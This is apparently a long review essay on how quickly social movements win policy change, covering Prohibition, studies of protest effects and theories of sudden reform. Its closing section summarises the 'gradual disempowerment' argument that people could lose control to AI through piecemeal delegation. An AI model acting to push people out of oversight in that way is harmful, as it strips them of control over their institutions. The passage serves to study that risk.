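The national ban was in force for almost 14 years, from January 1920 to December 1933. By Schrad's dates, the other nine national bans lasted a median of six years. The difficulty of amending the Constitution made Prohibition hard to win, but it also kept the ban in force for years after much of the public had turned against it.

Drys got some of what they wanted during Prohibition. *The Creation of the National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism*, a history of federal alcohol policy, cites a commission's finding that problem drinking and reported deaths from liver cirrhosis fell in the early years. Some of the effect may have lasted. From 1936 to 1941, Americans drank about 60% as much alcohol per person as in 1915, according to estimates cited by Kyvig and based on liquor tax payments. The Depression probably accounts for some of that fall, and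 tax records miss illegal liquor. But the temperance movement began as an effort to reduce drinking, and by that standard repeal did not undo all its work.

Prohibition also made later reforms harder. Kyvig argues that it put Americans off amending the Constitution, and that this contributed to the failure of the 1924 child labor amendment.

The temperance movement took 93 years to win national Prohibition, if success means enactment. It never succeeded nationally if a reform must also last 20 years, because repeal came sooner. Both measures are fair, so a list of durations should also include how long each reform lasted.

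The more moderate reformers did better in the long run. After repeal, 25 states licensed private sellers under closer supervision than before, and 15 sold spirits through government stores, which partly revived the idea of taking private profit out of the trade. Eight states still banned liquor sales in 1936. Mississippi kept its 1908 ban until 1966, about four times as long as national Prohibition lasted.

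## Statistical tests of whether movements cause policy change

Between 1928 and 1933, American voters turned against Prohibition, the repeal organizations recruited hundreds of thousands of members, and Congress came to support repeal. Any of these changes could have helped cause the others. A movement may win because it persuaded the public, or because it made politicians act on what the public already wanted. It may also have grown only because opinion was changing anyway. In that case, how long the win took depended mostly on how fast opinion changed, and the movement's work had little effect on it.

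Researchers have mostly tried to separate these possibilities with regression, which estimates how policy varies with protest while holding other influences constant. More recently, some have used rain on the day of a protest as a natural experiment.

### The case for public opinion

Paul Burstein, a sociologist at the University of Washington, is the leading skeptic of the claim that movements change policy. In 2002 Burstein and April Linton reviewed published tests of whether parties, interest groups and movement organizations affected policy, and found that at most about half showed an effect. They suspected that even these effects might disappear once researchers controlled for public opinion, which many studies had ignored. Politicians who want to be re-elected have good reason to follow the majority, so an organization will struggle to persuade them to oppose it.

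Burstein's best-known example is equal employment law. *Discrimination, Jobs, and Politics* (1985) followed the bills in Congress from the 1940s to the 1970s, as white Americans' support for equal treatment grew. Burstein concluded that Congress acted mainly because public opinion had changed, and that the civil rights movement contributed by making the issue urgent.

Polls support the point about urgency. *Agenda Seeding* (Wasow 2020) reports that the share of Americans who called civil rights the country's most important problem rose from about 5% in December 1962 to 48% in mid-1963, then fell almost as quickly. The rise coincided with the Birmingham campaign. If Burstein is right, much of the 23 years between Roosevelt's order on defense jobs and the 1964 act was the time it took for white support to grow, and protest influenced when Congress acted on that support.

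Burstein also thinks that movements are absent from most policymaking. His *American Public Opinion, Advocacy, and Policy in Congress* (2014) argues that most issues attract too little political activity for it to make much difference. If so, campaigning can't explain what happens to most bills, but it could still decide the few that attract a mass movement.

In the early 2000s Burstein credited public opinion with a substantial effect on policy, but has since become skeptical about that too. *The Impact of Public Opinion and Advocacy on Public Policy* (2024) covers articles published in 68 journals between 2000 and 2020 that estimated the effects of both opinion and advocacy. It concludes that most often neither influenced policy. Burstein allows that better measurement might reveal larger effects, and warns that the articles made little effort to generalize, so nobody knows whether they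 represent policymaking as a whole.

Recent evidence from Congress also suggests that majority support is often not enough to change policy. *Collective Representation in Congress* (2025) compared congressional decisions on 103 important issues between 2006 and 2022 with public opinion surveys. Congress sided with the majority on 55% of the issues. If those issues were a random sample, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points, so the result is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected by chance. A movement may therefore still wait a long time for policy change after winning over the public.

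### What happens when researchers control for opinion

Controlling for opinion is necessary if opinion causes protest, but it can hide a movement's influence if protest changes opinion. The full effect of protest has two parts:

total effect = direct effect + (effect of protest on opinion × effect of opinion on policy)

Suppose protest raises support for a bill by ten points, which raises the bill's chance of passing by five points, and protest has no other effect. A regression that holds support constant will then estimate the effect of protest as zero, when it is actually five points. If support had instead risen on its own and led people to protest, a regression that doesn't control for support would wrongly attribute the five points to protest. The statistics alone can't show which regression is right.

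Controlling for public opinion seems to matter less than Burstein and Linton feared. Katrin Uba's *The Contextual Dependence of Movement Outcomes* (2010) pooled articles published in eleven journals between 1990 and 2007. Studies that controlled for opinion were generally no less likely than other studies to find that movements and interest groups directly affected policy, although the result varied with how researchers had measured the organizations' resources and activity.

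Amenta and colleagues reached a much more favorable conclusion than Burstein. Of the 54 analyses of movements they reviewed, 50 found at least one positive effect on policy or another political outcome. They rated 18 of the effects strong, 20 modest and 12 weak. Burstein (2019), in *Testing Theories about Advocacy and Public Policy*, found that the predictions of 19 theories fit the data just over half the time.

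The two results are less contradictory than they look, because one counts movements and the other counts predictions. If a researcher tries four measures of a movement, such as its membership and its number of protests, and each has an even chance of showing an effect, at least one will do so 94% of the time:

chance of at least one effect = 1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 94%

That share is almost exactly the same as in Amenta's review. Journals may also prefer positive findings, which would inflate both figures. Still, far fewer than half of the predictions would come true by chance alone, so chance can't easily explain Burstein's result either.

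Comparing countries makes the evidence less dependent on a few famous American movements. In 2012 the political scientists Mala Htun and Laurel Weldon compared policies on violence against women in 70 countries between 1975 and 2005. They found that strong feminist movements independent of parties and the state predicted broader policies better than left-wing parties, women legislators or national wealth did. This is evidence against the idea that movements merely accompany economic development, but it is harder to rule out that changing attitudes to women produced both the movements and the laws.

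### Political mediation and the Townsend Plan

The sociologist Edwin Amenta argues that the search for a single average effect is misguided. In his theory of political mediation, a movement's influence depends on whether its tactics fit the political situation. Modest protest may be enough when the government and the responsible officials are sympathetic, but when they are hostile, a movement has to threaten something they value, usually their jobs. Organizing voters to replace a politician is therefore more threatening than occupying the politician's office.

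The Townsend Plan is Amenta's main test. In 1933 Francis Townsend, a doctor, proposed that the government pay everyone over 60 a monthly pension, funded by a national sales tax, on condition that they spend it by the end of the month. *When Movements Matter*, Brownlee's review of Amenta's book on the movement, gives the original amount as $150, which was more than the median family's monthly income. The demand soon rose to $200. By the end of 1934, about 1,000 Townsend clubs had formed, mostly in California and the West.

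The pension movement was much stronger in some states than in others, so researchers could compare them. *Age for Leisure?* (Amenta, Caren and Olasky, 2005) used state data from the 1930s and 1940s on Old Age Assistance, then the main public support for the elderly, and also analyzed a 1939 Senate vote on generous pensions. Its models controlled for public opinion, which addressed the skeptics' main complaint.

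The movement's electoral work measurably affected policy. States with more legislators endorsed by the Townsend Plan spent significantly more on old-age programs, and the movement's electoral activity influenced senators' votes in 1939. An earlier analysis by Amenta and others found that the movement also helped elect the representatives it endorsed.

Endorsements are imperfect evidence, though, because a movement endorses candidates who already agree with it, and some of them would have voted for pensions anyway. The result would be more convincing if endorsements had been distributed at random among similar candidates.

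The Townsend Plan's history also supports the theory, because the movement's influence rose and fell while its message stayed much the same. The movement grew quickly but could not present coherent testimony to Congress, partly because its organizers had neglected its understaffed lobbying operation. The $200 demand attracted members but then gave opponents an easy way to attack the more modest bills the movement sponsored. A movement can therefore reach its full size quickly and still lose years because it is badly equipped to get legislation passed.

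For a far-reaching reform in the United States, Amenta and colleagues think a movement probably needs five conditions:

- a favorable balance of parties
- an issue already on the agenda
- strong organization
- credible claims
- an electoral threat to opponents or help for friends

If each condition held in half of all years, independently of the others, all five would coincide about once in 32 years. A movement that could always supply the last three would wait only for the first two, which would coincide about once in four years. Real conditions aren't independent, and a party may hold power for a decade. But the example shows how preparation could greatly shorten the wait, even for a movement with no control over elections.

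In the same review, 47 of the 50 positive effects depended on some other factor, most often which party held power. This strongly supports mediation, although the literature Amenta reviewed included his own theory. With so many possible conditions, researchers can usually find one that was missing when a movement failed. The theory is most persuasive when they specify the conditions in advance and use them to predict which states or years should differ.

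### Environmental protest

According to Grist's *Where does our power originate*, Jon Agnone, then also at the University of Washington, used data from *The New York Times* to compare the effects of public opinion, institutional advocacy and protest on federal environmental laws between 1960 and 1998. Agnone concluded that protest amplifies the effect of public opinion. According to the Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026), when many people cared about the environment and many also protested, Congress responded in a way that neither concern nor protest could have produced alone. The fund gives money to protest groups, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

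Agnone's explanation is that legislators know most people favor environmental protection but can safely ignore them until protest draws attention to the issue. In the University of Washington's *Research shows protests get action on the environment* (2004), which reported early results, Agnone said that lobbying from the inside had little impact. Congress also seemed more willing to pass environmental laws in election years, when voters were paying attention.

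This would reconcile the two sides, since opinion would supply the majority and protest would lead that majority to affect policy. But the period covers only 39 years, and protest, concern and legislation all surged around 1970. When trends move together, small changes to a model can alter how much of the legislation is attributed to protest rather than concern.

*Useless Protest?* (Giugni, 2007) analyzed the American ecology, antinuclear and peace movements from the mid-1970s to 1995. It tested whether protest affected policy directly, through public opinion or powerful allies, or only in combination with them. Giugni concluded that the movements had little if any impact, and that any impact required protest, favorable opinion and powerful allies together. The evidence for that combination is thin, because Amenta and colleagues report that Giugni found no significant interactions.

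The different periods may explain much of the disagreement. Giugni's data begin after Congress passed the Clean Air Act of 1970 and the Clean Water Act of 1972, so they leave out the years when environmental protest had its best chance of winning. The issues also differ, since peace movements challenge military policy, where governments have strong reasons to resist. An average across environmental and peace movements may not describe either kind accurately.

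### Getting a bill introduced and getting it passed

A movement may also affect one stage of lawmaking and not another. Johnson, Agnone and McCarthy (2006) studied congressional attention separately from the passage of laws and found that the environmental movement had helped put its issues on the agenda. King and colleagues, who found a similar pattern for state suffrage bills, give two reasons why a movement's influence fades at later stages. Each stage has stricter requirements than the last, and meeting them uses up a movement's limited resources. Legislators also become more cautious as a vote gets closer to changing the law, and some who were willing to introduce a bill then withdraw their support.

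If the same pattern held for the federal suffrage amendment, a stronger movement could have saved little time at the start. The amendment reached the Senate nine years after the first national associations formed and was ratified 42 years after that. Halving the first period would have cut the total wait from 51 years to about 46. Most of the wait came in the later stages, where the movement would have had less influence.

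In *Signals or Mixed Signals*, Cornwall, King and colleagues estimated separately what helped suffrage organizations form and what led states to change policy. Their work suggests that the political conditions that encouraged women to organize did not always make lawmakers receptive. A researcher who took a strong movement as a sign of favorable political conditions could therefore expect victory too soon.

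In *Men, Women, and the Ballot*, a study of the timing of women's suffrage in American states and territories, Braun and Kvasnicka (2010) found that the scarcity of women in the West was the most important reason that region led the country. Men there may have had less to fear from sharing power with a small group of women, or may have hoped that the vote would attract more women. The short wait for suffrage in the West is therefore a doubtful measure of how well suffragists there campaigned.

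### Rain on the day of a rally

The best way to separate the effect of protest from that of public opinion would be to assign protests to places at random. Researchers can't do that, but they can use rain as an approximate substitute. People are less likely to attend a rally in the rain, and whether it rains on a particular day has little to do with local politics, once researchers account for how often it rains there.

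In *Do Political Protests Matter?*, Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013) applied this idea to the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending. On April 15, 2009, the deadline for federal tax returns, between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended rallies across the United States. The data cover rallies in 542 counties, with an average attendance of 815. The researchers counted a place as rainy if at least a tenth of an inch fell that day, then compared rainy and non-rainy places with a similar historical chance of rain.

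The calculation has two steps. Researchers first estimate how much rain reduced attendance, then how much it reduced the Republican vote in the 2010 congressional elections. Dividing one by the other gives the effect of attendance:

effect of protest = change in votes due to rain ÷ change in attendance due to rain

An increase in rally attendance equal to 0.1% of the population, or 100 extra protesters in a county of 100,000, raised the Republican vote share by 1.9 percentage points. Larger rallies also led sitting House members to vote more conservatively, and dry weather on the day of the rallies made Democratic members more likely to retire.

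These effects seem too large for the protesters' own votes to explain. Madestam and colleagues think that rallies built local groups whose members then recruited their neighbors. The effect on members of the House did not fade, which counts against the idea that protests work by showing politicians what voters already think. If they worked that way, a crowd that was small only because of rain should have misled politicians only until better information arrived.

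The method assumes that rain affects later politics only by changing attendance. If rain also makes a rally less inspiring or worsens its press coverage, the researchers may have attributed some of the effect of a better rally to its size. But this would change the estimated effect per protester more than the conclusion that the rallies mattered. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis with rain on other dates between 1980 and 2008, and none of those dates produced a combined effect as large.

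Other rain studies have been less successful. Dickens (2025), in *Do Protests Work?*, reviewed five natural experiments on American protest.

| Protest | Result | Strength of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earth Day, 1970 | Dry weather predicted greener attitudes from 1977 to 1993 and fewer birth defects in the 1980s | Rain on other days had no similar effect |
| Violent protests, 1960s | Less support for the protesters' side | Medium, in Dickens's judgment |
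| Tea Party, 2009 | More Republican votes | Strong results on checks with other dates |
| Women's March, 2017 | More votes for women candidates in 2018 | Rain did not predict attendance, so the researchers used other weather measures |
| Black Lives Matter, 2020 | More Democratic votes for president | Failed checks with other dates |

In the Black Lives Matter study, rain seemed to affect the election in six of the nine periods when it should have had no effect, including one a month before the protests began. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce fewer than one such result on average. Dickens therefore excluded the study from the pooled estimates. Dickens still puts the probability that protest works in some contexts at 90%, but discloses having donated to a group that organizes protests and preferring to find that protests work.

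Economists who followed 14 American protest movements between 2017 and 2022, however, found that protests drew a lot of online interest but usually had little effect on political views. The main exception was the protests after police killed George Floyd in 2020. A few well-studied successes may therefore make ordinary protests look more effective than they are.

Even a perfect rainfall study would miss a protest's effect on national law, because it compares places where it rained with places that stayed dry, and a federal law applies to both. If the Earth Day demonstrations had persuaded Congress to pass the Clean Air Act, the act would have cleaned the air in rainy counties too, so a comparison between counties would not count the cleaner air as an effect of protest. The method shows convincingly that a rally can change votes, but it can't show how many years sooner a national reform came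 because of a movement.

### Protest and voting in the 1960s

Wasow examined how Black-led protests affected news coverage, speeches in Congress, public opinion and voting. His theory of "agenda seeding" is that activists with little power can use disruption to get their concerns into the news, but their tactics affect whether the coverage is sympathetic. Police attacks on peaceful protesters tend to draw attention to the protesters' rights, while violence by protesters draws attention to order. In August 1967, about 41% of Americans named crime or unrest as the country's most important problem.

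Nonviolent protest, especially when it met repression, was associated with a gain of 1.6% to 2.5% in the Democratic presidential vote in nearby counties, according to a summary by PoliSciData. Violent protest in 1968 probably moved 1.5% to 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans and may have decided that year's election. In this case, protest could have sped up reform before 1965 and slowed it afterwards.

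The evidence that violent protests caused a backlash is better than the evidence that nonviolent protests produced a gain. Wasow used rainfall to estimate the effect of violence, but the nonviolent result rests on comparisons between counties that may have differed in other ways. Dickens rates the nonviolent result as low-quality evidence for that reason. For example, protesters may have chosen places where opinion was already moving towards them.

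Violent protest may not always cause a backlash. The political scientist Ryan Enos and colleagues found that the 1992 Los Angeles riot made voting more liberal on some education measures. Enos told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that racial attitudes have changed since the 1960s and that the riots of that decade were far more destructive than recent ones. Gamson's finding that groups using violence did slightly better than average also came from a different period, before television.

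### Starting change, speeding it up or marking it

Movements could affect the wait for reform in three ways that produce the same historical record. The table uses invented figures and assumes that each reform's chance of winning stays the same from year to year and that a movement forms at the beginning.

| The movement's role | Yearly chance without it | Yearly chance with it | Median wait without it | Median wait with it |
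| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starts the change | 0% | 4% | No win | 17 years |
| Speeds it up | 2% | 4% | 35 years | 17 years |
| Only marks it | 4% | 4% | 17 years | 17 years |

Movements might start policy change, speed it up, or only reflect a change in opinion, and a historian would see a typical wait of 17 years in all three cases. In the first case, 17 years is how long a movement typically takes to win reform, and a society without a movement would get none. In the second, reform would take longer without a movement. In the third, it would take just as long without one.

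For large movements, the evidence best fits the second case. The Townsend Plan raised spending on pensions that some states were already paying, and civil rights protest seems to have made Congress act on opinion that had been shifting for decades. Women's suffrage in the western states is closer to the third case, since an unusual shortage of women explains much of why the region adopted it early. The first case is the hardest to test, because testing it requires knowing what would have happened if nobody had organized.

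Few of these studies estimate speed directly. Those that do usually need a reform that many places could adopt at different times. In 2004, for example, Sarah Soule and Susan Olzak modeled the yearly chance that a state would ratify the Equal Rights Amendment. Congress passed the Civil Rights Act only once, so a similar model can't estimate how much longer it would have taken without the marches.

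## Why change often comes suddenly after a long delay

Many movements see almost no change in policy for years and then win a great deal at once. The number of states allowing same-sex marriage, for example, rose from six to 37 in six years. Some of this suddenness comes from what historians count. A national law either passes or doesn't, so even a reform with a constant 4% chance of passing each year would usually fail for many years before it succeeded. Chance less easily explains why dozens of states, or millions of people, change within a few years of each other. Scholars have offered three main explanations for these bursts: officials may ignore a problem until the pressure on them becomes too great, people may hide their opinions until others speak up, and a finished proposal may have to wait for a political opening.

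### Limited attention and institutional friction

In 1993, the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones proposed a theory of policy change called punctuated equilibrium. They argued that a policy usually stays stable because a small circle of officials and interest groups controls it and most people accept the idea behind it. Change comes when a different view of the policy attracts outsiders, such as a rival congressional committee. These outsiders spread the new view and draw in others, and the old arrangement can collapse quickly.

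Epp and Baumgartner (2014), in *How Robust are Distributional Findings of Punctuated Equilibrium in Public Budgets?*, calculate that press coverage of pesticides was 93% positive on average before 1957 and 29% positive afterwards. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, which often gets the credit for turning Americans against pesticides, came out in 1962, five years after that shift.

Jones and Baumgartner later attributed the long delays to limited attention. Officials receive far more warnings than they can act on, so they neglect most problems until the accumulated errors force a response, and then they may overreact. Rules such as vetoes and two-thirds majorities also make change harder. Suppose a law falls one point further behind public demand every year, on an invented scale, and the legislature acts only when the gap reaches 20 points. The law would stay the same for 20 years and then move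 20 points at once. If the legislature acted at a gap of five points, the law would change every five years. It would move just as far over a century, but the average gap would be 2.5 points instead of 10.

The main evidence comes from budgets. Baumgartner's *Discrediting the Status Quo* (2012) plots yearly changes in about 60 categories of US federal spending from 1947 to 2008. The vast majority fall between a 5% cut and a 15% increase. Very large changes are much more common than a bell curve would predict, and moderate ones are rarer. L-kurtosis, one measure of this shape, is 0.12 for a bell curve and 0.62 for the federal budget. *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2009) found a common pattern in many Western democracies.

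Baumgartner sees the same shape in total federal spending since 1791, which rose from $134 million to $332 million in one year when war broke out in 1812. He suggests that one process may operate at every scale. Fatke, Breunig and Jones (2020), in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods*, urge caution about such general laws because the graphs researchers use to detect them can mislead.

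The budget figures show that policy changes unevenly, but they are weaker evidence of delay. They pool all the yearly changes without keeping their order, so they don't show whether a long calm came before each jump. Segal and Baumgartner (2024), in *How budgets change*, looked at the changes in order and found that 65% of them belonged to runs of four years or more in the same direction. Medicare spending climbed fairly steadily from $19 billion in 1967 to almost $500 billion in 2014, while housing assistance jumped from $7.5 billion to $147 billion in 1974 and 1975. Changes within the long runs were just as uneven as the others. A sudden jump after decades of little movement is therefore only one of the ways policy changes.

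Many of the large changes don't last, either. Epp and Baumgartner took the top and bottom tenths of all yearly changes and checked how many the government soon reversed.

| Test for a temporary change | Share of large changes |
| --- | --- |
| At least 90% reversed within one year | 17% |
| At least 50% reversed within four years | 38% |
| At least 10% reversed within three years | 54% |

Disaster relief had the most temporary changes, since spending surges after a hurricane and then drops back, so these surges aren't reforms. Epp and Baumgartner also cite Peter John and Shaun Bevan's work on Britain, where about half of the apparent breakthroughs were procedural or attracted almost no public attention.

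Friction also means that small concessions can prevent a large one. Segal and Baumgartner cite Grace Skogstad's comparison of farm policy, in which Europe's system of state support adapted gradually in the 1990s and survived, while the more rigid American system was eventually overthrown.

### Hidden opinion

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. One person has a threshold of 0, another has 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. This brings in the person with threshold 1, the two of them bring in the next, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, someone would still break the window, but nobody would join, and the riot would end with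 one rioter.

The same rule could describe people deciding whether to strike, migrate or support a candidate:

number taking part next = number of people whose threshold is no higher than the number taking part now

In a threshold model, each person joins a riot once a certain number of others have joined. Two crowds of 100 can differ by only one person, yet one riots and the other stays mostly peaceful. A newspaper would probably call the first crowd radicals and the second solid citizens. A small difference can also have a large effect when thresholds follow a bell curve. If the average threshold is 25, about six people riot when the standard deviation is just below 12.2, and nearly everyone riots when it is just above. Opinion could therefore shift for years with little visible effect until one more small shift brought almost everybody out.

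Granovetter did not test the model on real crowds, and its fragility depends partly on people following their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated crowds whose members sometimes joined too early or hung back. At the critical standard deviation of thresholds, only a quarter of the crowds that followed their thresholds exactly reached nearly full participation. With slight randomness, crowds of 100 reliably reached it within about 25 rounds, because a few early joiners bridged gaps between thresholds. Crowds of 1,000 needed only about ten rounds. A single hesitant person is therefore unlikely to stop a national movement, but a shortage of people willing to go first is a more serious obstacle. In the simulations, random early joiners started a cascade in some crowds but not in others, so the outcome remained hard to predict.

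The economist Timur Kuran's *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) explains why observers can't foresee a cascade. People can publicly support something they privately dislike, which Kuran calls "preference falsification," so private anger can build for years while people appear loyal. In Kuran's model, people know that their own voice won't decide the outcome, so they weigh only the personal consequences of taking a side, namely rewards and punishments from others and the discomfort of pretending. As the opposition seems to grow, joining it becomes more attractive, and the people who most dislike the regime switch first.

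Kuran's evidence is mostly that the great revolutions surprised people who were well placed to foresee them. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran went into exile, a CIA study described his position as very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the opposition from abroad, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. Three days before the Russian monarchy fell in 1917, the British ambassador reported, "Some disorders occurred to-day, but nothing serious."

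Kuran (1991), in *Now out of Never*, applied the theory to the fall of communism in Eastern Europe in 1989. People had hidden their dislike of their governments, which made those governments look invincible, even to others who disliked them. Officials helped by keeping opinion research secret, and Czechoslovakia's bulletin of survey results carried a reminder that it was "not meant for the public". Once enough people lost their fear, each protest showed others that they were not alone and made the next one safer. Kuran thinks the speed of events also protected the uprisings, since Soviet conservatives might otherwise have had time to remove Gorbachev and send in the army. In a survey of East Germans a few months later, 76% said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise.

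The theory predicts that revolutions will come as a surprise, but the surprise of 1989 doesn't prove that people had been hiding their views. They might have changed their minds as they watched events. Only records of people's private opinions from before 1989 could settle this, and dictatorships rarely let anyone collect them. Surveys taken afterwards are less reliable because people may exaggerate how long they had opposed the regime.

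Later surveys suggest why people joined the East German protests. *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution*, which uses a 1990 survey of 1,300 Leipzig residents, found that political rather than economic discontent was a major cause of taking part. The sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp concludes from surveys that year that protesters had overestimated their chance of success. If so, mistaken optimism helped the protests grow. But respondents already knew that the protests had worked, so they may have remembered being more confident than they were.

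Hidden opinion should matter less for reform in a democracy, where ballots are secret and newspapers publish polls. But officials can still hide their doubts, as some members of the 1931 commission on Prohibition did.

### A committed minority in an experiment

In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues tested how large a stubborn minority must be to change what everyone else does. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the computer paired people at random and showed both partners the same photograph of a face, and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Nobody could see the whole group's choices, but after repeated rounds each group settled on one name. Confederates of the researchers, who made up about 15% to 35% of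 a group, then began using a different name and stuck to it.

Minorities of about 25% or more won over most of the rest of the group, while smaller ones failed. In a group of 24, six confederates were enough but five were not. The researchers had predicted a threshold near 25% from a model in which people choose the name that has worked best in recent rounds. The threshold in the model changes with the number of past rounds people remember, so 25% is not a universal figure.

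The experiment is an even less certain guide to politics. Participants had no reason to care which name won, whereas people often have money or beliefs at stake in a law. Nobody punished the confederates who pushed the new name, and no second minority held out for the old one. A real movement would also need a quarter of the population to be as steadfast as people following a researcher's instructions. Even then, a quarter of voters can't pass a bill that requires a majority. The experiment is more relevant to social norms, such as whether people feel able to support a cause openly.

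### Political windows

The political scientist John Kingdon studied what happens to proposals inside government. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he conducted 247 interviews over four years with people in and around the US government who worked on health and transport. He concluded that three streams run largely independently of each other. The first consists of problems competing for attention, such as rising costs or a series of accidents. The second consists of policy proposals, which specialists may draft and revise for years before any politician wants them. The third is politics, including elections and shifts in the national mood. A policy window opens when a new problem or a political change gives advocates a chance to bring the three together, and it usually closes soon. *Patterns of Gradual Change in Public Policy* (Segal, 2016) groups Kingdon's theory with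 others that describe punctuated change.

A crisis can open a window by discrediting the existing policy. Baumgartner points out that defenders of a policy can normally argue that it has stood the test of time and that any major change is risky. A visible failure weakens that argument, but major change remains unlikely without a widely accepted alternative. This fits Goldstone's finding that protest groups tended to succeed during national crises. Kingdon's windows can also be small and open on a regular schedule, such as when a law comes up for renewal.

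American drug regulation shows why a crisis and a prepared alternative both matter. In 1937 a medicine called elixir sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people, and the next year Congress required companies to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that new drugs were safe. Congress expanded the agency's powers in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects. Segal and Baumgartner, describing Daniel Carpenter's history of the FDA, write that between the two laws the agency slowly built up its capacity and its scientific case for stricter regulation. Kingdon called such work "softening up". The 1962 law reflects this work because it required companies to prove that their drugs were effective, although the thalidomide disaster had been about safety.

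### What the theories can predict

All three explanations imply that the date of a breakthrough will be hard to predict. Attention to one problem depends on what else is happening, nobody can observe thresholds in advance, and many crises begin outside politics.

Attempts to predict sudden changes have done badly. Epp and Baumgartner tried to predict large budget changes from seven factors, including party control of government and the number of agencies involved. A large change was about 90% less likely at the highest level of polarization in the House than at the lowest. But the model as a whole had a pseudo-R² of only 0.04, where 0 means that it predicts no better than the average rate.

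The theories are much better at explaining past events than at predicting new ones. This is a weakness as well as a strength, because they can explain either outcome. If a protest spreads, a historian can say that enough people had low thresholds, and if it dies out, that there was a gap in the thresholds. If a bill passes, the historian can say that the window was open. Kuran made a similar complaint about rival theories, arguing that a revolution exposes so many hidden conflicts that almost any theory of society can explain it afterwards. The complaint also applies to Kuran, who deliberately studied only revolutions that nobody had anticipated. Those cases can't show how often hidden opposition leads to a revolution and how often it stays hidden.

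In *The Coevolution of Social Movements*, Oliver and Myers wrote possible mechanisms of protest as equations and checked whether these could reproduce the pattern of real events, such as American riots from 1964 to 1971 and German protests from 1975 to 1989. Many theories could explain why protest increases, but very few could explain why it declines, and fewer still why it repeatedly rises and falls. Granovetter's basic model cannot reproduce a decline because, in it, nobody who joins ever leaves. The most plausible mechanisms involved outside rewards, competition between groups, and movements and their opponents adapting to each other. Oliver and Myers conclude that social structures limit the path a movement can take, but that chance also shapes it.

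Beissinger (2023) argues in *The Evolving Study of Revolution* that revolutions do not happen at random, because features of a government and a society affect how likely attempts are to occur and succeed. An observer may therefore be able to say where a breakthrough is likely but not when it will happen.

A long quiet period can precede either a breakthrough or permanent failure, so it doesn't show that a breakthrough is near. In a hypothetical group of 100 movements, half have a 5% chance of winning each year and half have no chance at all. After 20 years, about 18 of the first 50 would still be waiting, as would all of the other 50. The two kinds might look the same from outside, but only about a quarter of the movements still waiting could ever win.

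### Whether preparation shortens the final phase

Activists can prepare for a national crisis even though they can rarely cause one. A movement that already has a bill, experienced organizers and allies in the legislature should need less time once an opportunity comes. Beissinger notes that networks form in civil society, political parties, prisons and exile long before a revolution, and affect what the opposition can do when it gets its chance. Movements can also learn from failed attempts. In Leipzig, the Nikolai Church had held weekly prayers for peace since 1982, so protesters in 1989 had a known time and place to gather.

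These examples make it plausible that preparation saves time, but they don't show how much. Historians also rarely trace the preparations of movements that lost. The closest thing to an estimate is Shouse's figure of up to two years saved by the repeal campaign's early approach to state legislatures. However, the statistical study of the 1960 sit-ins found that organization had only modest effects. A better test would compare prepared and unprepared movements that faced the same crisis.

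Preparation may save more time by letting a movement use an opportunity it would otherwise have missed than by shortening the final campaign. If each of Amenta's five conditions for reform held in half of all years, a movement that always met the three within its control would wait about four years instead of 32. Shortening the final campaign from two years to one would save only one year. A study that measured only the final campaign would therefore miss most of the benefit of preparation.

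### What an average wait can tell

If breakthroughs depend on crises and hidden opinion, the average time to success is a poor guide to when a particular movement will win. Suppose that a certain kind of movement has a constant 4% chance of winning each year, and so an average wait of 25 years. After 20 years without success, such a movement's expected remaining wait is still 25 years, not five. If some movements can never win, a long wait is a reason to be less hopeful. Evidence that private opinion is shifting or that a proposal is gaining allies may justify more hope, but a movement's age alone does not.

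An average is more useful for planning across many movements. A donor who supported 20 movements of this kind could expect six or seven to win within ten years, without knowing which. But that forecast is reliable only if the movements win independently of each other. If most of them depended on the same national crisis, the donor might see no victories in one decade and a dozen in the next.

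## Projections of how fast work and decisions pass to AI

Forecasts of how long it will take people to delegate work and decisions to AI systems range from about a year to most of a century. They differ so much partly because forecasters are predicting different events. Some estimate when AI will be able to do a task, and others when most firms will use it for that task. Giving AI the authority to act without a person checking each decision is a further step. Delegation may also become hard to reverse at some point, because people can no longer take the work back without unacceptable losses.

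A hospital might own software that reads scans as well as its radiologists do, and run it on every scan while a doctor still signs each report. If the hospital drops the signature, it has given the software authority. It could bring the signature back a month later, unless it has dismissed its radiologists and nobody is training new ones. Years could pass between any two of these steps, and a hospital might never dismiss its radiologists.

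### The gradual disempowerment argument

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control through a long series of decisions to use AI that each seemed sensible, without the sudden seizure of power found in most stories of AI catastrophe.

They first ask why economies and governments serve people at all. Part of the answer is deliberate action, such as voting, striking and boycotting, but they think the larger part is that these systems have always needed human work. Firms pay people because they need workers, and those workers' spending determines much of what firms produce. Labor has received about 60% of American national income for more than a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of it. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, so even dictators have a reason to keep some of them content.

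AI could remove that need. A company whose staff approve every decision may lose business to one that lets AI decide, and a government may fear falling behind its rivals. As AI does more of the work, wages become a smaller part of the economy and workers' preferences count for less. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to please its citizens, as some oil-rich states do now. Automated security forces would not defect, so protest campaigns would lose one of the main ways they have brought down governments.

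Remedies such as taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income may only shift the problem. People could still buy what they need, but they would depend on a government that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a milder outcome, in which people grow richer but lose influence over decisions, from a worse one, in which they can't afford land, energy or food.

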